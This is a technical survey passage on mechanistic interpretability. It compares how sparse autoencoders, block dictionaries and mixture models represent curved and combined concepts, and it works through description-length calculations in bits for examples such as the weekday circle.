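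Two months after Sharkey's post, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 151 very small transformers. Each had to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks did this by giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number, and copying whatever they attended to. A proof consisted of a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the weights, and an argument that the result is valid for any weights. The proof's length was roughly the number of operations the program performs.

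| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check the network's three pathways separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use what is known about how the pathways work | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees.

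The main obstacle was noise from parts of the network that do nothing useful. These parts add small errors that mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way, and over several components the guarantee can become worthless. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* responded to the paper by proposing heuristic explanations, which give up the certainty of a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to test any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity.

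In episode 40 of the same podcast (Filan, 2025), Gross said the project had begun as an attempt to prove things about networks and had become a way of measuring explanations, because proofs are so hard to get. He said he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to applying it to larger networks.

He also described how a dictionary of activations could become part of a proof, using a crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on the activations of all layers joined into one long vector. The proof would encode the whole dataset as the active atoms and their strengths for every token. It would first calculate the network's accuracy if the crosscoder were perfect. It would then have to bound the distance between the real and encoded activations, and follow that error through the network.

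Doing this separately for every input would save nothing over running the network. The proof therefore needs a further assumption, such as the atoms interacting only by addition, which would let each go through the network on its own. The bits that researchers count for activations correspond to the encoded dataset, which is only part of the proof. If blocks shorten that part but make the errors harder to follow through the network, the complete proof could still be longer than one built from single directions.

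## How the price of a curved concept depends on the code

Researchers who measure description length must decide whether the code can exploit the fact that some atoms usually fire together and others never do. For a curved concept such as the weekday circle, that decision can reverse the ranking of linear and structured decompositions.

### Birds and other animals

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with the concepts "animal" and "bird". An ordinary SAE would store one atom for birds and another for all other animals, so no activation would use both. A hierarchical code stores an "animal" atom that is active for birds too, and it includes information about "bird" only when "animal" is active.

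The source gives formulas for both codes but no frequencies, so suppose animals appear in 10% of activations and birds in 2%. Let H(p) be the entropy of something present a fraction p of the time. The flat atoms take H(0.08) + H(0.02) = 0.5436 bits per activation. The hierarchy takes H(0.10) + 0.10 × H(0.20) = 0.5412 bits, although L0 rises from 0.10 to 0.12 because a bird now uses two atoms.

A sender with the flat atoms can match the hierarchy's 0.5412 bits by naming one of the three possible cases (no animal, a bird, another animal) instead of reporting on each atom separately. No code can use fewer bits on average, because 0.5412 bits is the entropy of the three cases. The hierarchy therefore does not always give the shorter description, contrary to what Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude.

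| Atoms in the dictionary | Bits if coded separately | Bits if coded jointly |
|---|---|---|
| "Bird" and "other animal" | 0.5436 | 0.5412 |
| "Animal" and "bird" | 0.6104 | 0.5412 |

The reduction in description length therefore comes from the code, not the dictionary. If the sender reports on each atom separately, the hierarchical dictionary gives the longer description of the two.

Ayonrinde and colleagues make an exception to separate coding for trees like this one. In the forum version, they add that the encoder and decoder must share the hierarchy, since the dependencies would otherwise be hard to identify when counting bits. The rule is reasonable, but it lets only one of the two dictionaries exploit its dependencies.

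The difference here is only 0.0024 bits. When two rare atoms with frequencies p and q never fire together, coding them separately takes only about 1.44 × p × q more bits than coding them jointly. The difference is much larger when atoms fire together.

### One circle, several prices

This worked example uses a circle of fixed radius on which every angle is equally likely. We assume for now that the receiver knows the circle is active and needs only the position. The code lengths below are calculated for this example, not measured in a network.

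To tile the circle, we divide it into n equal arcs, give each arc one atom, and reconstruct every point in an arc as the arc's average. As a fraction of the variance, the error is

1 − (sin(π/n) / (π/n))².

A tolerance of 1% requires 19 tiles, since 18 leave an error of 1.01% and 19 leave 0.91%. Specifying one of the 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, bits. A tolerance of 20% requires only four tiles, or 2 bits. Sending the angle instead, rounded to one of 19 or four values, takes the same number of bits and leaves about the same error.

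With a two-dimensional block, the sender transmits two coordinates, each with half the variance. At a tolerance of 1%, the Gaussian rate is ½ log₂ (1/0.01) bits for each coordinate, or 6.64 bits in total. At 20%, the total is 2.32 bits. The block takes more bits than the tiles because the Gaussian formula allows for points at every distance from the centre, although all the real points lie at one distance. Using this fact, a sender could keep the block's two directions and send the position on the circle in 4.25 bits.

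At the 1% tolerance, the tiles need 17 more atoms than the block. With 768 numbers per atom and 8 bits per number, the extra atoms take 104,448 bits, or about 0.1 bit per use if the circle is active a million times. The tiles save 2.4 bits per use, so they make up for their larger dictionary after about 44,000 uses.

So far, the tiles have had no strengths to encode. The upper bound that Ayonrinde and colleagues apply to GPT-2 adds 7 bits for the strength of every active atom, which raises the tile code to 11.25 bits and makes the block code shorter. The block code stays shorter until the tolerance falls below about 0.002%, which would require more than 400 tiles.

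The receiver doesn't need those 7 bits on a circle of fixed radius. A reader of the forum version suggested using a different precision for each feature, since some might only be on or off. The researchers had rounded all features equally finely, but they replied that their full procedure measures the entropy of each atom's rounded strengths, which is small for an on-or-off feature. A tile's strength in a real SAE often varies across its arc, so its entropy would probably fall between 0 and 7 bits.

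The strength becomes necessary if the radius varies, for example because the network represents some concepts more intensely than others. If the radius is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5, the shortest code that divides both the angle and the radius evenly at 1% error uses 26 tiles and four strengths, which takes 6.70 bits. The block still takes 6.64 bits.

| How the sender gives the position | Bits at 1% error | Bits at 20% error |
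|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius: name of a tile | 4.25 | 2.00 |
| Fixed radius: rounded angle | 4.25 | 2.00 |
| Fixed radius: block, Gaussian rate | 6.64 | 2.32 |
| Fixed radius: tile plus a 7-bit strength | 11.25 | 9.00 |
| Varying radius: tile plus a rounded strength | 6.70 | 2.32 |
| Varying radius: block, Gaussian rate | 6.64 | 2.32 |

If the positions followed a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, the Gaussian rate would be exact and no code could use fewer bits than the block code. Whether the tile code or the block code is shorter therefore depends on how much the radius varies, which researchers can measure before computing either code length.

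Changing the tolerance can also change which description is shorter. The same reader asked whether two SAEs could each give the better description at a different tolerance, and the researchers expected so but had not tested it rigorously. Such a reversal occurs even for the circle of fixed radius. Two tiles take 1 bit and leave an error of 59%, which the block reaches with 0.75 bits. With three or more tiles, the tiles need fewer bits than the block for the same error.

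Tiles become much less attractive when a concept has more dimensions. If a concept combines three independent circles and each atom covers one combination of arcs, the dictionary needs 19³, or 6,859, atoms. Naming one atom takes 12.7 bits, compared with 19.9 for a six-dimensional block, but the dictionary adds 42 bits per use when spread over a million uses. The tiles would need almost six million uses to match the block's total description length.

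### Why separate coding favours tiles

The code must also specify whether the circle is active. The table compares three ways an SAE could represent a circle that is active for 1% of activations. The SAE could use one of 19 tiles, two directions that always fire together and whose two coordinates take 6.64 bits, or three neighbouring atoms out of 19 for each point, so that their arcs overlap. The table includes the bits needed to report every inactive atom but omits the strengths of the 19 atoms. Both columns give bits per use of the circle at about 1% error.

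| Active atoms | Coded separately | Coded jointly |
|---|---|---|
| One tile of 19 | 12.33 | 12.33 |
| Two directions, always together | 22.80 | 14.72 |
| Three neighbours of 19 | 32.2 | 12.33 |

The two codes differ by less than a hundredth of a bit for the tiles. Separate coding adds 8 bits for the pair of directions, because the sender reports the same fact twice, and 20 bits for the overlapping atoms.

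Requiring separate coding therefore favours the dictionary that cuts a circle into the most exclusive pieces. A block code avoids part of this problem by encoding a group's presence only once. Under joint coding, the code for the pair of directions is still 2.4 bits longer than the code for the tiles, but only because the Gaussian rate does not account for the circular structure.

### Sending the centre of a bump

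Long before SAEs became popular in interpretability, Zemel and Hinton pointed out in *Developing Population Codes By Minimizing Description Length* (1993) that any method that sends each hidden unit's activity separately tends to produce units that are independent of one another. When one unit's activity helps predict another's, sending them separately repeats information, and training for short messages removes this redundancy.

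Some parts of the brain use population codes, in which many units with overlapping ranges respond to one quantity and the pattern of their activity gives its value. Such a code still works if a few units fail, and it can represent many more values than it has units. But it is highly redundant, so it seems to need a long description if the sender has to describe every unit.

Zemel and Hinton gave each hidden unit a position in a space of only a few dimensions, which they called an implicit space. If the units' activities form a bump of a standard shape in that space, the sender can transmit the bump's centre, and the receiver can work out every activity from it. With 100 units and 7 bits per number, sending the activities separately would take 700 bits, while sending a centre in two dimensions would take 14.

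Real activities never form a perfect bump, so the sender must also transmit the differences. Zemel and Hinton minimised the sum of two squared errors, each scaled by a fixed variance. One is the misfit between the hidden activities and the best-fitting bump, and the other is the error in the reconstructed input. Training changes both the weights and the units' positions, so the network learns to produce activities that take few bits to describe.

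They tested this on 8-by-8-pixel images. In one experiment, each image showed a simple shape in a random place, and the network had 100 hidden units at random positions in a two-dimensional implicit space. After training on 400 images, each unit responded to shapes in one small area, and together the units covered all places. When the shape could also rotate, they used a three-dimensional implicit space and 1,000 images, and the network again learned a population code that reconstructed the input accurately.

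In another experiment, each image contained a horizontal or a vertical bar. The network moved the units for horizontal bars and those for vertical bars to opposite corners of a two-dimensional space, so the space represented both the bar's position and its type. A joint code can thus produce an efficient arrangement that nobody specified. It can also put different concepts into one space, which is a disadvantage if each space is meant to represent a single concept.

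Zemel and Hinton had to choose the number of implicit dimensions beforehand. They proposed starting with many and counting bits for each coordinate according to the ratio of its variance to the precision required. A coordinate with the same value for every bump would add no bits. Fel and colleagues count bits for the coordinates of blocks in much the same way.

Like Ayonrinde and colleagues, they did not count the bits needed to describe the model. A companion paper, Hinton and Zemel's *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length, and Helmholtz Free Energy*, also leaves these bits out, and it treats two older methods as special cases. Vector quantization assigns each input to one stored vector, so the code is only the name of that vector, as with tiles. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses a few directions and ignores how many bits each coordinate needs, so it resembles a block whose coordinates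 add no bits. Each method's description looks short partly because of the bits it leaves out.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues studied how SAEs represent curved concepts in practice. They say that an SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point on it to within a set error. The group can have at most as many atoms as the flat space around the manifold has dimensions, so a circle may use two. The alternative is tiling, which they divide into two kinds. In shattering, each atom covers its own region and hardly any fire together. In dilution, several atoms fire for each point, and the active group changes gradually along the manifold.

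They prove that a small reconstruction error implies capture if the dictionary meets two conditions. It must already contain k atoms that span the manifold's k-dimensional space, and the cosine similarity of any two atoms (the cosine of the angle between them) must be below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, all atoms must be more than about 70 degrees apart. Neighbouring tiles in the example above are 19 degrees apart, so the theorem doesn't cover a dictionary that has begun to tile. The theorem also assumes an idealised procedure for choosing the active atoms instead of a trained encoder.

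To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial 128-dimensional activations. They started with 48 manifolds, six versions each of eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation was the sum of four points, each from a different manifold, plus a little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 atoms on two million such activations and allowed between 3 and 25 atoms to be active at a time.

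They then checked how well each manifold's true contribution could be reconstructed from a few atoms, about as many as the manifold had dimensions. The SAEs shattered the manifolds when very few atoms were active and diluted them when many were. At intermediate numbers of active atoms, a compact group of atoms spanned each manifold.

The paper's results are not entirely consistent about where this middle range lies, so its existence is better supported than its exact position. The reconstruction score peaked at about four active atoms, while the atoms separated most cleanly into one group per manifold at about 8 to 16. Four atoms would allow one for each active manifold, but the manifolds average about 2.6 dimensions, so capturing all four at once should take around ten.

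Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and most SAEs had a target of 64 to 256 active atoms. For concepts such as temperatures, colours and years, adding atoms kept improving the reconstruction well past the number that capture would require. The SAEs had diluted the manifolds, often spreading one over about ten times as many atoms as it had dimensions.

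When the concept was the calendar year, some atoms fired for years with the same last digit, while others identified the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the work, describes two atoms on the temperature manifold. One is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and fires at one end, and an atom for extreme heat fires at the other.

In the circle example, the gap between separate and joint coding is largest under dilution. If real SAEs dilute most curved concepts, their published bit counts may be far higher than those of a joint code for the same atoms. Bhalla and colleagues did not count bits, so the size of this effect in Llama is unknown.

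### Recovering the groups

A joint code needs to know which atoms belong together. Bhalla and colleagues look for this in the firing patterns, with a method from physics called the Ising model. It records each atom a as on (sₐ = 1) or off (sₐ = −1) and gives a whole pattern s the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jₐᵦ sₐsᵦ + Σ hₐsₐ).

hₐ reflects how often atom a fires, apart from the influence of other atoms. The coupling Jₐᵦ is positive if atoms a and b tend to fire together and negative if they tend not to, after accounting for all the other atoms. Captured manifolds should therefore produce positive couplings, shattered manifolds negative couplings, and diluted manifolds a mixture.

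They compared five measures of similarity on nine atoms, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, how likely one atom is to fire given that another does, separated the three concepts best. The angle between atoms did not separate them. Engels and colleagues had used angles to find the weekday circle, but angles can fail to group atoms of the same concept, because atoms on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions and the two directions of a captured plane may be perpendicular.

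The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias when applied to a whole SAE for Llama, as well as one that seems to represent the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call the approach a workaround. Diluted manifolds have no uniform pattern of couplings, and atoms that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* measured how much such grouping helps on synthetic data made up of half straight segments and half curved shapes. The score is the share of a concept's variance that the best-matching atom, group or block recovers.

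| Method | Concepts independent | Concepts correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE atoms grouped by values (ValuePCA) | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE atoms grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping recovers much of the difference between atoms and blocks when concepts occur independently, but it can merge different concepts that tend to occur together. A joint code would have the same problem if used to infer structure, because it saves bits whether two atoms fire together because they share a manifold or because the text often mentions two concepts at once.

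A block dictionary can capture a concept compactly, but training does not always produce that result. Concepts still split across blocks in a nearly ideal setting, with the right number of active blocks and enough dimensions in each for any of the shapes. Making overlapping blocks compete for activations reduced the splitting and raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90% on the correlated data. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* uses outlines of labelled objects during training to gather each concept into one group. For object categories left out of that guidance, a single group detected 66% of the image crops containing the object, compared with 59% for a block dictionary trained with the same kind of labels but without GGF's starting directions and adaptive weights. Both had a false-positive rate of about 5%.

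A joint code also needs bits to describe the dependencies. A full table of couplings between 32,768 atoms has about 537 million entries. At 8 bits per entry, the table adds 4.3 bits per activation over a billion activations, but about 4,300 over a million. A sender could avoid sending most of these bits by keeping only the strongest couplings. A block dictionary is the extreme case, in which the sender transmits no couplings.

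### When one manifold absorbs the dictionary

Tiling can also use up atoms that an SAE could have spent on other concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing N atoms among the concepts in the data. Concept i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ atoms, and training minimises

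Σ pᵢL(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = N.

Here L(n) is the smallest loss for one concept represented with n atoms, including its error and sparsity penalty. The sum has this form only if each atom represents only one concept and different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. Real SAEs don't meet these conditions.

If every concept is a single direction that is either on or off, one atom is enough for it, and a larger SAE simply finds rarer concepts. A manifold can keep absorbing atoms because each new tile lowers the loss a little more. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each concept falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

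N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for instance, an SAE ten times as large would find only five times as many concepts. In one simulation, the most common concept was a manifold and all others were single directions. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million atoms found only three million concepts.

Whether real SAEs benefit from adding more tiles depends on the shape of the manifold. On a circle of fixed radius, SAEs with the usual penalty kept reducing their loss until they had dozens of tiles. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 atoms, with β at about 0.05. But when the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the improvement stopped at about two atoms per dimension. The SAEs had learned a set of axes, with one atom for each direction along each axis.

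This property also determined whether tiles or blocks needed fewer bits. Michaud and colleagues consider a varying distance more realistic and call this probably the strongest argument against the pathological case.

Their estimates of α are weaker. They measured how quickly firing frequency falls with rank in two SAEs for Gemma, found exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, and suggested that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But under their own formula the exponent is −(1+α), so these measurements would make α negative, which the model does not allow. They also derive a speculative range of 0.07 to 0.34 from the rate at which language models improve with size. They leave open whether real SAEs are in the pathological range.

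They also looked for tiles directly by measuring the angle between each atom and its nearest neighbour. In SAEs for Gemma, few atoms had a very close neighbour. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 atoms whose cosine similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97, but in the one they examined, those neighbours never fired. This is evidence against very fine tiling, but it doesn't exclude coarser tiling, because neighbours among 19 tiles on a circle have a similarity of only 0.95. This test could easily miss the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found, which involved perhaps tens of atoms per manifold.

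Counting bits at a fixed error tolerance would limit tiling in a way that the usual training objective does not. Once 19 tiles bring the error on a circle below 1%, a twentieth only increases the number of bits needed to name a tile, from 4.25 to 4.32. The sparsity penalty does not include the bits needed to store or name another tile, so training can keep adding tiles as long as they reduce the loss even slightly.

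### What to fix before counting

Limiting the number of tiles is easier than favoring the curve over the tiles. If the sender may describe the dependencies, an angle on a circle of fixed radius takes as many bits as the name of a tile. The curve can then have the shorter description only because its dictionary is smaller, with two directions and a radius instead of 19 directions. This saves about 104,000 bits, minus the bits needed to specify that the shape is a circle. Researchers would have to decide in advance how many bits that specification takes and how many activations to spread the saving over. Over a billion uses, the saving is about 0.0001 bits per use, which is too small to decide between the curve and the tiles in practice.

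The curve saves more bits as the tolerance tightens. At an error of 0.01%, tiling the circle takes 182 atoms, and the curve saves about 1.1 bits per use over a million uses. The saving grows much faster with the number of dimensions, as in the three-circle example. Researchers need a separate reason for the tolerance they choose, because tightening it just to favor the curve would be circular reasoning.

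The number of bits also depends on the distribution of positions. If the weekday ring contains only seven states, as Gupta and colleagues found in Llama, a code with seven atoms identifies the day in 2.81 bits with almost no error. An angle code that treats every position as equally likely takes 4.25 bits at 1% error. A sender who knows that only seven angles occur could shorten the angle code, but the message would then only identify one of seven tiles.

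## Whether concepts add together or exclude one another

The circle calculations covered one concept at a time. A real activation usually represents several at once, such as the day, the topic and the language of the text. In the sum-of-manifolds model, each concept contributes a point, and the activation is the sum of these points. In a mixture model, the activation comes from a single region, so "Monday, in a French article about football" needs its own region. Which model gives the shorter description depends on how freely the concepts combine.

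### What a union leaves out

If two concepts can each move an activation along one axis of a plane, a mixture with one region per concept can produce only points on the two axes, which are the union of the two lines. The sum of the lines is the whole plane, because every point in it is a horizontal step plus a vertical one. Bhalla and colleagues call such a set by its mathematical name, a Minkowski sum. For two circles in separate planes, the union is only the two circles, while the sum is a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions.

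Suppose one concept contributes (3, 0) and the other (0, 4), so the activation is (3, 4). Either region alone misses one of the contributions. The method of Shafran and colleagues can average the reconstructions from several regions, with weights that sum to one, but every average of (3, 0) and (0, 4) lies on the line between them. The closest point on that line to the activation is (1.08, 2.56), which leaves 23% of the squared length unexplained. Doubling both contributions before averaging them equally would give (3, 4), but the method can't do this because it calculates the position inside each region as if that region alone had produced the activation.

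Fel and colleagues describe the mixture as a block code with exactly one active block. The mixture can represent sums of concepts only by storing a separate region for every combination that occurs.

### One hundred planes

Suppose a network has 100 concepts, each with its own two-dimensional subspace, and exactly three are active at a time. There are 161,700 possible sets of three, so identifying one takes 17.3 bits if they are all equally common. A sum combines three of the 100 planes, while a mixture has a separate six-dimensional region for each set. Describing an activation takes the same 17.3 bits either way, plus six coordinates for its position.

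At d = 768 and 8 bits per number, the sum's dictionary of 100 planes takes 1.2 million bits, while the mixture's dictionary of 161,700 six-dimensional regions takes 6 billion. Spread over 100 million activations, that is 0.01 bits per activation for the sum and 60 for the mixture.

The mixture would also be harder to learn. Each region would have about 620 activations for estimating its 4,608 numbers, while each plane in the sum has three million for 1,536 numbers, because every combination that includes its concept provides data. With ten active concepts instead of three, there would be 17 trillion combinations, and most would never occur in any dataset.

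The result changes if most combinations are absent because the concepts exclude one another. The next table gives the number of bits needed to name the active concepts and store the dictionary when only some sets of three concepts occur, all equally often.

| Sets of three that occur | Mixture: name | Mixture: dictionary | Mixture: total | Sum, any set allowed | Sum, with a list of allowed sets |
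|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 161,700 (all) | 17.3 | 59.6 | 76.9 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| 10,700 | 13.4 | 3.9 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 13.4 |
| 2,000 | 11.0 | 0.7 | 11.7 | 17.3 | 11.0 |

If fewer than about 7% of the possible sets occur, the mixture has a shorter description than a sum that allows any set. However, the sum can also be restricted to the sets that occur. Listing 2,000 allowed sets takes about 35,000 bits, which is negligible over 100 million activations, and makes the sum's description slightly shorter than the mixture's. As with the tiles on a circle, much of the advantage comes from the code for the support rather than from the stored parts.

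When concepts never occur together, a mixture and a sum both store the same 100 planes. The mixture needs log₂ 100, or 6.6, bits to identify the active plane. The sum needs 8.1 bits if it encodes each concept separately, because that code allows for combinations that never occur.

A mixture can also encode position in fewer bits. The receiver already knows the centre of each region, so a point in a region with ten directions of variation needs ten coordinates. A block of directions passes through the origin, so it would need an eleventh dimension to reach the same points, which adds roughly 7 bits to every activation that uses the block.

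Some theoretical work assumes that representations are mixtures. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) argues that a network should compress its tokens towards a mixture of low-dimensional Gaussians on separate subspaces, and derives a transformer-like architecture from a measure of how well it does so. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* proposes an alternative to the SAE and proves that its best solutions recover certain data spread over a union of manifolds. This model's codes were sparser than those of SAEs of equal capacity, with no larger error, including on language-model activations. Neither paper establishes that the activations of an ordinary language model lie on a union of subspaces or manifolds, but they show that exclusive regions are a serious candidate.

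### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Shafran and colleagues provide the largest test on language models, using a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measurements with a few hidden quantities and treats the rest as independent noise in each measurement. An MFA fits a separate factor analysis to each region, so every region has its own centre and directions of variation.

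Unlike an SAE, an MFA assigns a probability density to every activation. Training lowers the average of −log p(x), which equals the ideal code length apart from a constant that depends on rounding. Training therefore directly minimises the data part of a two-part code, but does not count the bits in the dictionary.

The researchers trained 12 such models on two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Each model trained on 100 million activations, starting with centres found by a standard clustering method. Some regions were broad, such as one for film and book genres, and others were narrow, such as one for the word "National". Within the "National" region, one direction led towards sports leagues and another towards committees and congresses. Adding regions made more of them narrow in Gemma, but most of Llama's were still broad at 32,000.

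A single concept often covered several regions. Among 670 regions from the 8,000-region models, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% shared it with all three. For example, happiness and surprise had separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. This resembles the way SAE atoms tile a manifold. Choosing a mixture therefore still leaves the problem of deciding which stored parts belong to one concept.

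Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers each, so a dictionary of 32,000 regions, each with a centre and ten directions, contains 1.4 billion numbers. Storing these at 8 bits each takes 115 bits per activation when spread over the 100 million activations used for training. Naming the region takes another 15 bits, and ten coordinates at 7 bits each take 70. The total is roughly 200 bits, more than half of it for the dictionary. This is far below the 1,405 bits for the GPT-2 SAE, but it leaves out the residual, which could be large because only ten directions have to capture how 4,096-dimensional activations vary around a region's centre.

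### How the regions compare with SAE atoms

To compare interpretability, Shafran and colleagues took 50 activations for each method and split each one into parts. An MFA gives two parts: the centre of the region and the offset from it. An SAE gives one part for each active atom. They added up the lengths of all the parts and calculated the share that came from parts judged interpretable. The average was 0.96 for the MFAs and 0.29 for published SAEs.

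The gap is large, but the two methods were tested differently. Graduate students judged each offset by whether the activation's nearest neighbours in the region shared a concept that distant points lacked. A language model judged each SAE atom by whether an existing description of it fitted the text, so a poor description would count against a good atom. The score also does not account for the residual, so a method that replaced every activation with the centre of an interpretable region would score 1.

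Experiments on the networks are stronger evidence. In one benchmark, researchers try to find the part of an activation that represents one variable, then change that part to change the network's answer. The variables were the continent, country or language associated with a place, and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The MFAs scored 4 to 15 percentage points higher than the SAEs on all eight combinations of task and model. For the continent task on Gemma, the MFA scored 85.7% and the SAE 71.7%. A supervised method, trained to find each variable, scored higher than the MFAs on six of the eight combinations.

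A further test on Gemma separated centres from offsets. With only the centres, the scores for continent, country and language barely changed, but the multiple-choice score fell from 80% to 39%, so the position of the right answer is represented largely by variation inside regions. Multiple-choice questions can be on any topic, so a sum could represent this position with one direction, while a mixture needs a direction in every region where the position matters. The result suggests that at least some of the variation adds to the region instead of being specific to it.

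The centres were also good targets for steering, which means changing an activation to influence what the model writes. Steering scores combined relevance to the intended concept with fluency. Moving activations towards a centre gave a median score roughly twice that of SAE atoms on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, with one layer as an exception. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method. Using more regions gave no consistent improvement.

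### A synthetic test with known sums

Fel and colleagues compared the two models on artificial data built from known parts. They created 128 concepts in a 128-dimensional space, half of them straight segments and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Every activation was the sum of points from four concepts, without noise. They trained each method on 300,000 activations and scored it on 100,000 new ones.

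For each concept, they found the block whose activity best predicted the concept's presence, then measured the fraction of the variance in the concept's contribution that this block alone could reconstruct (R²). An SAE could use as many atoms as the concept had dimensions. A procedure given the true active subspaces reached an R² of 0.99.

The comparison included SMixAE, a method that Francel proposed in 2026 for finding manifolds in language models. Its encoder divides its output into groups called experts and compresses each group to a few coordinates. Only the experts with the longest coordinate vectors across a batch of activations stay active. Several experts can contribute to one activation, so the method is not a mixture in the sense used here, despite its name. Francel had already noted that SMixAE did poorly on this kind of data.

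| Method | Mean R² per concept | After changes by Fel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Block codes (three versions) | 0.93–0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| SAE | 0.53 | |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

Fel and colleagues changed SMixAE to allow negative coordinates in full and to select the strongest experts separately for each activation. Both changes make it more like a block code. For the MFA, they kept the learned subspaces but dropped the averaging. They selected the few subspaces that best fitted each activation and found the sum of points from those subspaces that came closest to the activation, sometimes after brief further training.

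The data were sums, so the test shows what happens when the sum model is true, not whether it is true of a network. The mixture could not have stored every combination, because there are 10.7 million sets of four concepts and 300,000 training activations can include at most 3% of them. The rise from 0.38 to 0.88 is more informative, because it suggests that many of the mixture's regions corresponded to single concepts and that the method failed mainly because it could not add them. Fel and colleagues call the repaired version a heuristic, since it no longer matches the assumption the MFA was trained on. For future work, they suggest a version of factor analysis that allows several factors at once.

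The block scores also depend on the set-up, since blocks reached only 0.77 in the synthetic test in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*.

Conversely, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which adds concepts together, can use more atoms than needed when concepts exclude one another. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) constructs data from two equally common Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. The obvious sparse code has two atoms, one pointing to the centre of each cluster. The paper shows that a wide SAE can reach a lower loss with many more atoms, regardless of the sparsity penalty's strength or the amount of data.

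The description length in this example depends almost entirely on the tolerated error. Each coordinate varies around the cluster's centre with a variance of 1. If the tolerated error is at least that large, the description only has to name the cluster, which takes 1 bit. If it is 0.25 per coordinate, describing the position within the cluster takes another 100 bits under either model, because the variation there has no structure that could shorten the description. Description length can then be weak evidence of whether the data form a mixture, even when they plainly do.

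### When several dimensions are one feature

A related problem arises inside a block. Several dimensions may represent one concept, or they may hold several concepts that would be better described separately. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, the first version of their paper on the weekday circle, proposed a test. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it meets either of two conditions:

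- It is separable, meaning that it splits into two parts whose values are statistically independent. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- It is a mixture of two cases that never occur together, one of which needs fewer dimensions. Their example is a code with a separate direction for each language a token might be in.

A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible. In this model, activations are sums of many irreducible features, so concepts can add together, but exclusivity helps determine what counts as a single concept.

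Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the separability index measures how close a feature comes. It is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. Mutual information is the number of bits saved by encoding two quantities together instead of separately, so the index is a difference between two code lengths. It is zero if some rotation allows the parts to be encoded separately without using extra bits.

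If the days of the week are seven equally common points, evenly spaced on a circle, naming the day takes 2.81 bits. Sending the two coordinates separately takes at least 4.76 bits, even with the best choice of axes. The separability index is the difference, 1.95 bits, so splitting the circle into two independent directions would add that many bits to the description every time a day of the week occurs.

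The mixture index measures the largest share of points that lie in a narrow band around a line, or around a flat surface in higher dimensions. In two artificial examples, it was 36% for a feature that mixed a line with a cloud and 18% for an irreducible feature. A feature with a high index can take fewer bits to describe because some of its points need fewer coordinates. For example, if a two-dimensional feature lies exactly on a line for a third of its occurrences, recording whether each point is on the line takes an average of 0.92 bits. Omitting a 7-bit coordinate for the points on the line saves an average of 2.33 bits, so the net saving is 1.4 bits per occurrence.

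The test and a bit count can still give different answers. Latitude and longitude may be independent, which makes them two features under the test, but they are present for the same tokens. If places occur in 1% of activations, encoding the presence of both coordinates once, in a shared block, saves about 8 bits per place. Any Gaussian cloud is also separable, since some rotation makes its coordinates independent. Fel and colleagues use a formula that treats positions inside a block as Gaussian, so the saving they measured can't come from the kind of dependence that makes a circle irreducible.

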